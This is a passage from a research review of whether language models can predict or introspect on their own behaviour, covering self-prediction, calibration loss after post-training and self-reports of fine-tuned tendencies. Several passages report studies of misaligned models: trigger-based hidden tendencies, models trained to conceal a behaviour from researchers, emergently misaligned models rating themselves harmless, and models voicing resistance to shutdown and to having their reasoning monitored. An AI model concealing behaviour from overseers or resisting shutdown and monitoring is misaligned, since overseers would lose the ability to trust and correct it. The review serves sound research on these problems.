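This experiment compares two versions of one model, as the injection studies do. It shows that when further training changes a model's behaviour, its self-predictions can change to match. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) describes a related effect in models trained to explain how they would respond under different conditions. The models' behaviour drifted during this training, and their explanations matched the new behaviour more closely than the training answers did. The paper presents this as potentially stronger evidence of privileged access than an advantage over another model.

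Binder and colleagues suggest that self-simulation could explain why the predictions follow the behaviour. When the model processes the question about Mount Fuji, its earlier layers may work out the continuation and its later layers may extract the second character. Fine-tuning that changes the continuation would then also change the prediction, because both use the same parameters.

Self-simulation would also explain most of the failures. The models could not beat the baseline at predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of a response. A model produces a long response one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so it can't compute the whole response internally before answering.

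In another experiment, the researchers trained models to predict whether they would abandon an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, but GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%. Both did much better than the 50% baseline, apparently by learning which questions make a model abandon its answer. Training on self-prediction also did not consistently improve results on most other tests of self-knowledge, or on tests of whether a model can coordinate with copies of itself.

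### The similarity objection

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) argue in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that a model may predict itself best simply because it is more similar to itself than to any other model. GPT-4o, for example, may predict Llama poorly just because the two models differ in their training data and in much else.

They tested 21 open models without any further training. For each pair of sentences, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" and the same sentence with "is", they measured a model's preference in two ways. The direct measure compares the probabilities that the model gives to the two sentences:

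direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2).

The prompted measure compares the probabilities a model gives to the answers "1" and "2" when it is asked which of two sentences is better, averaged over both orders of the sentences. If a model has access to its own probabilities, its answers should match its own direct preferences better than they match those of an equally similar model.

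To test this, the researchers took every pair of models A and B, including each model paired with itself, and fitted the equation

match between A's answers and B's direct preferences = a + b × similarity of A and B + c.

Similarity here is the correlation between the two models' direct preferences. The term c depends on how the models are related and is zero when A and B are the same model. If models had special access to their own probabilities, c would be negative when A and B are different models, because A's answers would match B less well than their similarity predicts.

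In the main analysis, c ranged from 0.002 to 0.026 for pairs of a base model and its chat version, across six sets of sentences and word-prediction tasks. None of these values differed significantly from zero. Once similarity is taken into account, a model's answers therefore predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of its base or chat counterpart. Comparisons among the largest models also showed no sign of special access.

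This is the most direct evidence on variants in the self-prediction literature, but it does not show whether post-training makes models better at reporting their probabilities. The analysis combines base models' answers about chat models with chat models' answers about base models. Measuring the effect of post-training would require separate results for how well each version reports its own probabilities. In a comparison among base models alone, versions of OLMo 2 that differed only in the order of their training data matched one another as well as they matched themselves.

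The absence of an effect is not decisive, because the answers matched the direct preferences only weakly. In the grammar experiment, the correlation never exceeded 0.25, even within one model, so an advantage would have been hard to detect. The result is also consistent with *Looking Inward*, which found that models predicted their own behaviour poorly until they were trained on that task.

Self-simulation would produce a similarity effect, because a model that predicts an answer by computing its own will also correctly predict other models that would give the same answer. The findings of Song and colleagues are therefore evidence against a model having special access to itself, but not against self-simulation. A stricter test would train variants of a base model to predict one another, or use two models that differ only in their random starting point. No published study appears to have done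 this.

The same objection applies to some newer positive results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that, in five model families, a model's own explanation of its answer helps others predict its behaviour better than a different model's explanation does. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both predict that an employee will leave, but for different reasons, and they disagree once the employee's education and length of service change. Each model's explanation describes its own reasons better, as one would expect. The comparison would be stronger if the other model had the same reasons as well as the same answer.

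Ordinary fine-tuning may also produce some self-prediction. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to begin its responses to 500 questions with a word randomly assigned to each question. The model could then answer questions such as "What will my first word likely be?", which it had not seen in training. But it could choose only among the 50 assigned words, so a model that had learned to associate each question with a word could succeed by producing that word whenever the question appeared.

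### Self-knowledge or knowledge of AI assistants

A model might also predict its behaviour correctly because it knows how AI assistants usually behave. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this on nine evaluations of behaviour such as giving in to pressure, lying and breaking rules. They tested 12 model configurations, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without a reasoning mode. In the pressure test, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each academic subject, then asked it to estimate those rates.

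The table shows the average correlation between the predictions and the measured rates. A value of 1 would mean that the predictions rose and fell in exact proportion to the measured rates, and a value of 0 would mean that the two had no linear relation.

| Information given to the model | Question about itself | Same question about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
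| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Asking a model about itself predicted its behaviour no better than asking it about AI agents in general. When models were given the exact questions, other models' answers about themselves (correlation 0.35) predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did. The average measured behaviour of the other models was a better predictor than either (correlation 0.53). Frontier models did not report their own behaviour significantly more accurately than smaller ones.

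These results do not contradict those of the contest between GPT-4o and Llama, because most of them concern models that were not trained to predict themselves, and the predictions are about rates of complex behaviour, not the first few characters of a response. Some of the evaluations also showed little difference between models. On the test of general knowledge, differences specific to each model made up only about 4% of the variation that could be measured reliably. The failure is more informative on evaluations of rule-breaking by agents, where such differences made up as much as 97%.

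Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour, and the models learned to predict some of it. The training also changed that behaviour, so the predictions partly described the models as they were before training. The improvement did not carry over widely to predictions of other behaviours. In the GPT-4o test, by contrast, the predictions followed the model's new answers. The results may differ because a model can simulate its next word much more easily than how often it will do something across many long conversations.

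Models consistently gave rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Post-training could well cause this, since it teaches the assistant to describe itself as harmless and honest. But the study compares finished models, and testing that explanation would require asking several variants of one base model the same questions.

### How self-prediction differs from injection tests

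In a self-prediction test, a model predicts what it would do in an imagined situation. It can pass by running its usual computation on the imagined prompt, without representing anything about that computation. To pass an injection test, however, the model has to detect a change that researchers make to its computation while it is answering.

Fine-tuning also limits what self-prediction can show about differences between model variants. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models that had already been post-trained, such as GPT-4o. If they had repeated the experiment on a base model, any difference in results could have come from the earlier post-training or from how well each version learned to predict its own behaviour. The same problem affects Lindsey's suggestion to train variants to report injections before comparing them.

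In self-prediction tests, however, a strict reporting threshold can't suppress a correct answer the way it can suppress the report of a detected injection. A question about the second character of a response has no "yes" or "no" for a model to favour, and it doesn't invite a trained denial of having thoughts.

Post-training can change how predictable a model's behaviour is, so comparing raw self-prediction accuracy before and after it can mislead. Suppose a base model completes number sequences with an even number 55% of the time, and its chat version does so 80% of the time. Always predicting "even" would be right at those same rates. If each model predicts its own behaviour with 82% accuracy, the base model beats that guess by 27 points and the chat version by only two.

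Binder and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by choosing test prompts on which the trained and untrained models' answers varied by about the same amount, and their results held. Studies of variants would need to do the same, because post-training often makes a model's responses less varied.

A related ability has been easier to follow through the stages of training. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured how uncertain OLMo-3 32B was about each next token while it read its own text and text by other models. A model that is less uncertain about its own text may in some sense recognise it. The base model showed no difference between the two kinds of text. After SFT the model was less uncertain about its own text, but only when the text carried the marker for the assistant's turn. After DPO the effect no longer depended on the marker, and reinforcement learning made the effect stronger.

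Both SFT and DPO use text that the model did not write during that training, so the model did not need to learn from its own responses. DPO is also the stage at which OLMo-3.1-32B first reported injections with few false positives. The two results may be related, but having lower uncertainty is different from reporting an injection. A post-trained model may write in a narrower style, which would make its text easier for it to predict even without a mechanism that identifies the author. The effect of the marker after SFT suggests that style is not the whole explanation.

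### Does successful self-prediction count as introspection?

Under Binder and colleagues' definition, model A introspects if it correctly reports a fact about itself that a stronger model B, given the same training data and question, would not report. A's advantage over B is therefore evidence of introspection, whatever mechanism produces it.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, call a report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism that helped to cause the report. They do not require the model to have an advantage over an observer. Their example is sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. They asked Google's Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, it wrote a plain fact about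 the size of elephants and answered "low". At a high temperature, it wrote about "relentless hordes" and answered "high". The temperature affected the answer through the sentence.

They reject another of Gemini's reports under the same definition. After writing a poem, Gemini claimed to have read it aloud several times, which it can't do. The claim most likely comes from what people have written about writing, not from anything that happened while Gemini composed the poem.

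In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object that anyone could have guessed the sampling temperature from the sentence. They compare the model to a patient who learns that he has a fever by reading a thermometer. On their definition, introspection must give more reliable information about an internal state than any method available to an outsider using equal or less computation.

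They tested the temperature example on two GPT and two Gemini models. When asked for a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always reported a high temperature, whatever the actual setting, and when asked for a factual one they reported a low temperature. In a second experiment, the models judged their own temperature no better than another model's, and did no better than chance at either. This is good evidence that the models relied on the style of the text. It has little bearing on self-prediction, where neither model A nor model B can read A's answer before predicting it.

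The condition on compute matters for self-prediction because an outsider can always find out what a model would say by giving it the prompt. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their particular tasks useless in practice. For a single word, running the model takes about as much compute as asking it to predict itself, and is far more accurate. Self-prediction can therefore meet the stricter definition only if the outsider is limited to using another model. Song and colleagues themselves cite *Looking Inward* as evidence of privileged self-access in larger models after fine-tuning.

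Lindsey finds the stricter definition more convincing than the other two, but he classes self-prediction as self-modelling, not introspection. He accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict others, and attributes this to their privileged access to their own learned concepts. He thinks the experiments don't show that a model is aware of how it processes information.

Singh and colleagues similarly separate privileged access from second-order computation (computation about the model's own computation). They accept that self-simulation gives privileged access, since the prompt alone does not reveal the simulated response. But finding the second letter of "Fuji" is a computation about a word, not about the model's own computation, even if the model was about to say that word. An injection test comes closer to requiring second-order computation, provided that the model detects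 the altered activations and not just a general disturbance.

The dispute is partly about terminology, but it affects which evidence can be combined. A model that predicts its own behaviour well after fine-tuning may still be unable to detect an injection. Until someone tests the same model variants on both tasks, success at one is weak evidence of success at the other.

### Knowing what it knows

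Models can also predict whether they will answer a question correctly, and post-training may make them worse at this form of self-prediction. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Lindsey cites 2022 work by Kadavath and colleagues, who found that large models' probabilities were reasonably well calibrated when the answer options were in a suitable format. OpenAI later reported that GPT-4 lost much of its calibration in post-training.

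Newer comparisons of base and chat models largely confirm that instruction tuning worsens calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points, but it also raised calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, by 13.1 points. Putting the questions in the chat format added another 2.7 points of error, so the format accounts for only a small part of the increase.

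Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), like preference training, can make models overconfident. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports overconfidence after SFT on several instruction datasets. It also reports that label smoothing, which trains the model towards slightly less than 100% probability for each target token, reduced the problem. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) reports that the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to the phrasing of a question than the base version.

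These results might apply only to the probability of a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) therefore measured a model's confidence in the meaning of its answer. The researchers sampled many responses to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If 70 of 100 responses name Paris in some form, the confidence is 70%. Across models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Instruction tuning with reinforcement learning systematically broke this calibration.

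A simple example shows why the two kinds of training should differ. Suppose a model faces many questions with two possible answers, and the answer it favours is right 60% of the time. It gives that answer with probability p. Pretraining minimises

loss = −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p),

which is lowest when p is 0.6, exactly the model's accuracy. Reinforcement learning that gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one maximises

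reward = 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p,

which is highest when p is 1. The model should then always give its favoured answer, with a confidence of 100% and an accuracy of 60%. Its accuracy has risen from 52%, the value of the reward at p = 0.6, while its calibration has been lost. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes a remedy, which is to add a reward when correct responses agree with one another and incorrect ones disagree.

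Nakkiran and colleagues theorise that a base model will be calibrated if it can easily learn to predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. Step-by-step reasoning makes this prediction harder, because the answer depends on reasoning the model has not yet produced, and even base models were miscalibrated when they reasoned this way. The same difficulty may explain why Binder and colleagues' models failed on long responses.

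If this theory is right, pretraining already gives a model some information about its own future answers, but the model may not be able to report it. Binder and colleagues point out that a base model can have calibrated probabilities for its next token and still be unable to say whether it knows an answer before giving it. Lindsey adds that the circuit that judges whether a model knows about a person or place appears to be separate from the one that retrieves the facts. A model could therefore judge its own knowledge correctly without examining what it has retrieved.

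A loss of calibration does not show that a model has lost information about which of its answers are likely to be right. Suppose a base model has a confidence of 60% on questions it gets right 60% of the time, and 80% on questions it gets right 80% of the time. If post-training raises these confidences to 90% and 97%, calibration is much worse, but the model separates the easier questions from the harder ones just as well. This resembles a change in the reporting threshold that leaves sensitivity intact. Measuring how well each model's confidence ranks its correct answers above its wrong ones would distinguish a loss of information from a loss of calibration alone.

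Calibration compares a model's confidence with how often it is right, whereas self-prediction compares its forecasts with its own behaviour. The example model that always gives its favoured answer would be badly calibrated but could predict its own answers perfectly. Post-training can therefore make a model worse at judging whether it is right while making its behaviour easier for it to predict.

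## Models describing tendencies they acquired in fine-tuning

In self-prediction studies, researchers mostly ask a model about behaviour that its developer gave it. In another group of studies, they first fine-tune a model on examples of a new tendency and then ask the model to describe it. Because they chose the tendency, they know the right answer, as in concept injection. Unlike an injection, which alters a model's activations for one conversation, fine-tuning alters the model itself, and the researchers ask what the model generally does.

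### Risky choices and insecure code

Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, trained models on choices such as one between a guaranteed reward and a 50% chance of a larger one. The correct answer in training was always the gamble, but no example described it as risky. In a new conversation, they asked a model how it would describe its predisposition when choosing between lotteries. It answered "Risk-seeking" in an exchange that Lindsey quotes. A model they trained on code with security flaws could say that the code it wrote was insecure.

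The model could not have copied these answers, because no training example contained a self-description. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-Interpretability* that two explanations remain. The model may have some access to its tendency, or training it to take risks may also have trained it to call itself risk-seeking.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the experiments on open chat models. One was a game in which the model tries to make the user say a secret word. The table shows how often the models correctly described their tendency after training with LoRA on every layer or with the smallest possible LoRA on one layer.

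| Tendency | Model | Every layer | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking risks | Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 82% | 85% |
| Making the user say "ring" | Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 66% |
| Making the user say "spring" | Gemma 2 27B | 68% | 56% |

The paper gives no rates for the models before fine-tuning. The nearest substitute is a test that applied what a model had learned about one tendency while asking about the other. The model gave the target answer only 10–22% of the time.

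A model could answer some of the questions correctly without introspection. Training on gambles may make all words related to risk more probable, including "risk" as the answer to "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" Other questions require a number, such as a rating on which 100 means completely secure code. Making the word "insecure" more likely would not obviously lower that rating. Separate scores for the numerical questions would therefore be more informative than the combined scores that Bozoukov and colleagues report.

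### Reporting randomly chosen weights

Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models could report something much more detailed than a general liking for risk. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options always differed in the same five attributes, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and +100. The decision-maker chose the option with the higher score:

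score = ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + … + ω₅o₅,

where ω is the weight of an attribute and o is the option's value for it on a common scale.

As an invented example with two attributes, suppose Macbeth's weights are +60 for natural light and −90 for floor area. A condo with values of 0.9 for light and 0.8 for area scores 54 − 72 = −18. One with values of 0.4 and 0.2 scores 24 − 18 = +6, so Macbeth takes the smaller, darker condo. Someone who knew only what people usually want would expect Macbeth to take the larger, brighter one.

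The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, without ever stating the weights. The models then made 50 new choices in each role, and the researchers estimated the weights behind them by fitting

log-odds of choosing A = constant + w₁d₁ + … + w₅d₅,

where d is the difference between the two options on an attribute. The fitted weights w show what the model actually learned. In separate conversations, the researchers gave the models further pairs of options and asked only how heavily they weighted each attribute, so the models could not work out the weights by looking back at their own choices.

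| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the training examples and weights the model used | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights the model used and weights it reported | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same weights and reports from the model before fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Weights used and reported, after training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The third row is a control. The original chat models' near-zero correlations rule out that the fine-tuned models had simply kept some ordinary preferences and reported those. If they had, the original models should have been able to guess the weights too. A general push towards one concept can't explain the result either, because a model has to give different numbers for Macbeth's condos and Thor's refrigerators.

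A correlation of 0.54 is still moderate, since it means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights GPT-4o used. Some of the remainder must be measurement error, because the researchers estimated each set of five weights from only 50 choices.

For the last row, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for 50 decision-makers and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the two halves. They used the original random weights as the correct answers, even though the models had learned slightly different ones. The differences probably reflected common sense, and the researchers did not want the models to improve just by learning to report it.

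Training the models to report their weights also helped with 100 new decision-makers whose choices the models had never seen. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini. This result is harder to interpret because the models now relied on their ordinary ideas of what such characters would prefer. Those preferences are easy to guess from common sense, and the training might have taught the models to express their guesses better on a scale from −100 to +100. Asking another model to guess the same weights would help to distinguish this from self-knowledge.

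Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that their models introspect. Fine-tuning may have given the models a tendency to report the weights without introspecting. Singh and colleagues describe one way this could happen. The model may have stored a fact about its preferences during training, such as "Macbeth dislikes large condos", and later retrieved it without monitoring how it makes a decision.

This would be causal bypassing, because the report would not depend on the decision process. Researchers could test for it by training a second model on the same choices, described as someone else's. If the second model reported the weights equally well, the first model's success would not depend on the decisions being its own.

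### Learning a tendency through one added vector

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied what changes inside a model that learns to take risks. They found that LoRA training of a single layer of Gemma 3 12B, around layer 22, worked as well as training all the layers.

They compared the vectors that their LoRA added to the activations at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of these vectors lay along the same line, although the LoRA could have added a different vector at each token. They then left the model's parameters fixed and trained a single vector, which they added just before the model answered. That was enough to make the model choose riskily or safely and describe itself accordingly.

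Bozoukov and colleagues got similar results for insecure code and the word game. Their smallest LoRA was already close to a single vector, because for an input x it adds

α(a · x)b,

where a and b are trained vectors and α is a fixed number. Since a · x is also just a number, the LoRA can only add more or less of b. But they also trained vectors directly, and these produced correct self-descriptions in 87% of replies about code and 61–66% of replies about the word game.

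Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model already has a representation of risk that many of its computations use. Adding a vector for risk would then affect both its choices and its answers about itself. When they applied the logit lens to a vector for safe behaviour, the top ten tokens included "cautious", "cautions" and words for lowering or reducing in several languages, as well as "clarinet".

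### The link with concept injection

Concept injection also works by adding a vector, and Lindsey argues that models' awareness of their tendencies comes at least partly from a mechanism similar to those in his experiments. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* says only that the mechanisms may be related.

Adding a risk vector resembles injecting a thought mainly in the intervention itself. To detect an injected thought, a model has to report that something unusual is present. A model with an added risk vector only has to answer "risk" when asked for its preference, much as a bread vector makes a model more likely to say "bread". It may never represent that it has a tendency or that anyone has changed it.

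Bozoukov and colleagues found that the vectors for risk and insecure code were almost perpendicular. Removing the components that a risk vector shared with the code vectors left at least 92% of replies correct. They conclude that models have no universal representation of self-awareness. But vectors for two different subjects should differ even if the model uses a common mechanism to report on both. In Gemma 3 27B, evidence carriers for very different concepts act on the same gates. Resetting those gates while a model describes its attitude to risk would test more directly for a common mechanism.

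A vector can also change a model's behaviour without changing how the model describes itself. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) added vectors to four open chat models as they played two gambling games and, separately, answered two personality questionnaires. They counted an effect only if it was clearly larger than that of random vectors.

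| Source of the vector | Changed the choices in the games | Changed the questionnaire answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own choices in a game | 16 of 16 tests | Weakly and inconsistently |
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person or a broad personality type | 0 of 40 tests | 31 of 40 tests |
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in a game | 11 of 16 tests | 24 of 32 tests |

The instructions are only a partial exception. Their vectors lost about two thirds of their effect on behaviour once the researchers removed surface cues, such as a preference for larger quantities. The researchers could also make a model describe itself as cautious while it took more risks, or the reverse, by combining one vector that changed its choices with another that changed its self-description.

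This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' result, where a vector trained only on choices changed both. But the vectors trained on choices in one game kept only 7% of their effect in the other, so they may have represented something like "turn over more cards". Wang and colleagues trained on many different scenarios, which makes a vector for risk in general more likely. A model may describe a tendency correctly only when training happens to produce a direction that also affects its self-descriptions.

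### When the report and the behaviour differ

Models have more trouble reporting when a tendency applies than reporting the tendency itself. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. It learned this almost perfectly, even with a single added vector, but did worse than the original model when asked whether its behaviour depended on a trigger. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a similar problem in models trained to report what they had learned. A model might correctly report that it switches to French but invent the reason, such as the user greeting it in Spanish.

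Later training can also change a model's report more than its behaviour. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which can make a model harmful in unrelated conversations. They then tried to reverse the change by training on correct answers or secure code. The table gives averages across the three sizes on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1. The original chat models averaged below 0.1 on both measures.

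| Training data | Measure | After harmful training | After corrective training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | Harmfulness of replies | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Trivia | The model's rating of itself | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Code | Harmfulness of replies | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Code | The model's rating of itself | 0.36 | 0.23 |

Across 15 model versions, self-ratings of harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79 with measured harmfulness, and Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that the ratings track how harmful a model is. But after corrective training on trivia, the models rated themselves almost as harmless as the originals while their replies remained much more harmful. The scoring may exaggerate this gap, because the harmfulness score uses the worst of ten replies to each prompt and the self-rating is an average.

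The trivia models learned to answer questions incorrectly, so they might call themselves evil just because that is the wrong answer. Training on insecure code teaches wrong answers less directly, which makes the rise in self-ratings among models trained on it better evidence of self-knowledge.

Researchers can also train a model to hide a tendency. Shenoy and colleagues tested their adapter, which helps models report learned behaviours, on two models that had been trained not to confess theirs. One had learned to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. Neither model ever admitted its behaviour when asked directly, but with the adapter they described it in 22% and 26% of replies.

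This resembles masking, and here the researchers know that training produced the denial. The adapter might have built a new ability to report, but in another model a single added vector more than doubled the rate of correct reports across many learned behaviours. As with the single vector trained on Gemma 3 27B, the information in those reports must have come from the model itself. The adapter often made models report behaviours they did not have, so the fairest baseline for the 22% and 26% would be how often it produced the same two descriptions in other models.

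### Training the report itself

In all these experiments, researchers trained a behaviour and then looked for a matching report. Chua and colleagues (2026), in *The Consciousness Cluster*, did the reverse by fine-tuning models on claims of consciousness. According to the summary in *When AI Says It Feels* (Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba, 2026), the models began to express sadness about being shut down, a dislike of having their reasoning monitored, and a desire for lasting memory and autonomy. None of these preferences appeared explicitly in the training text. The effect was largest in GPT-4.1 and smaller in Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1.

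Fine-tuning can therefore directly train a model to report a state that researchers have not established it has. The new statements also went beyond the training text, so a self-description that is absent from the training data did not necessarily come from introspection. A model that has learned to claim consciousness may add other things a conscious AI might say, and a model that has learned to take risks may likewise describe itself as a risk-taker. Researchers can check the risk-taking description against the model's choices, but they can't tell from its accuracy how the model produced it.

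A model that can accurately report a trained tendency may not be able to report its ordinary behaviour as accurately. Blandfort and Pawar gave models a record of how they had behaved in some situations and asked them to predict their behaviour in others. The average correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, given the same records, predicted the models' behaviour better than the models themselves did, with a correlation of 0.28. Ordinary tendencies may be harder to report because they vary from one situation to another, whereas a fine-tuned model may have seen thousands of examples of a single tendency.

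### Which versions researchers have tested

These studies check models' reports against a known change, but they provide little evidence about how earlier post-training affects those reports. Plunkett, Bozoukov, Vaugrante, Shenoy and their colleagues all started from chat models, though some of them use "base model" to mean a model before their own fine-tuning. No published study appears to have trained the same tendency into a base model, a helpful-only variant and a production model and then compared their descriptions of it.

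One of the closest comparisons, by Vaugrante and colleagues, tested successive versions of the same chat model, but those versions differed in the tendency being studied. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) fine-tuned a helpful-only variant of GPT-4o. Before this fine-tuning, the variant sometimes recommended suicide to users unprompted, and training it on harmless text written by people made this more common. The experiment tested behaviour rather than self-description, but it shows that variants are hard to compare because they may already differ in the tendency that researchers want to instil.

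Researchers could compare the public checkpoints of OLMo-3.1-32B. They would train each checkpoint on the same risky choices until all of them chose risky options equally often, then ask each one about itself and about other AI systems. The question about other systems matters most for the base model, which can write as any speaker and may not connect "you" with its own choices. A test with insecure code would need more care, because a helpful-only variant might report writing bad code more readily than a production model even if it had no more information about what it writes.
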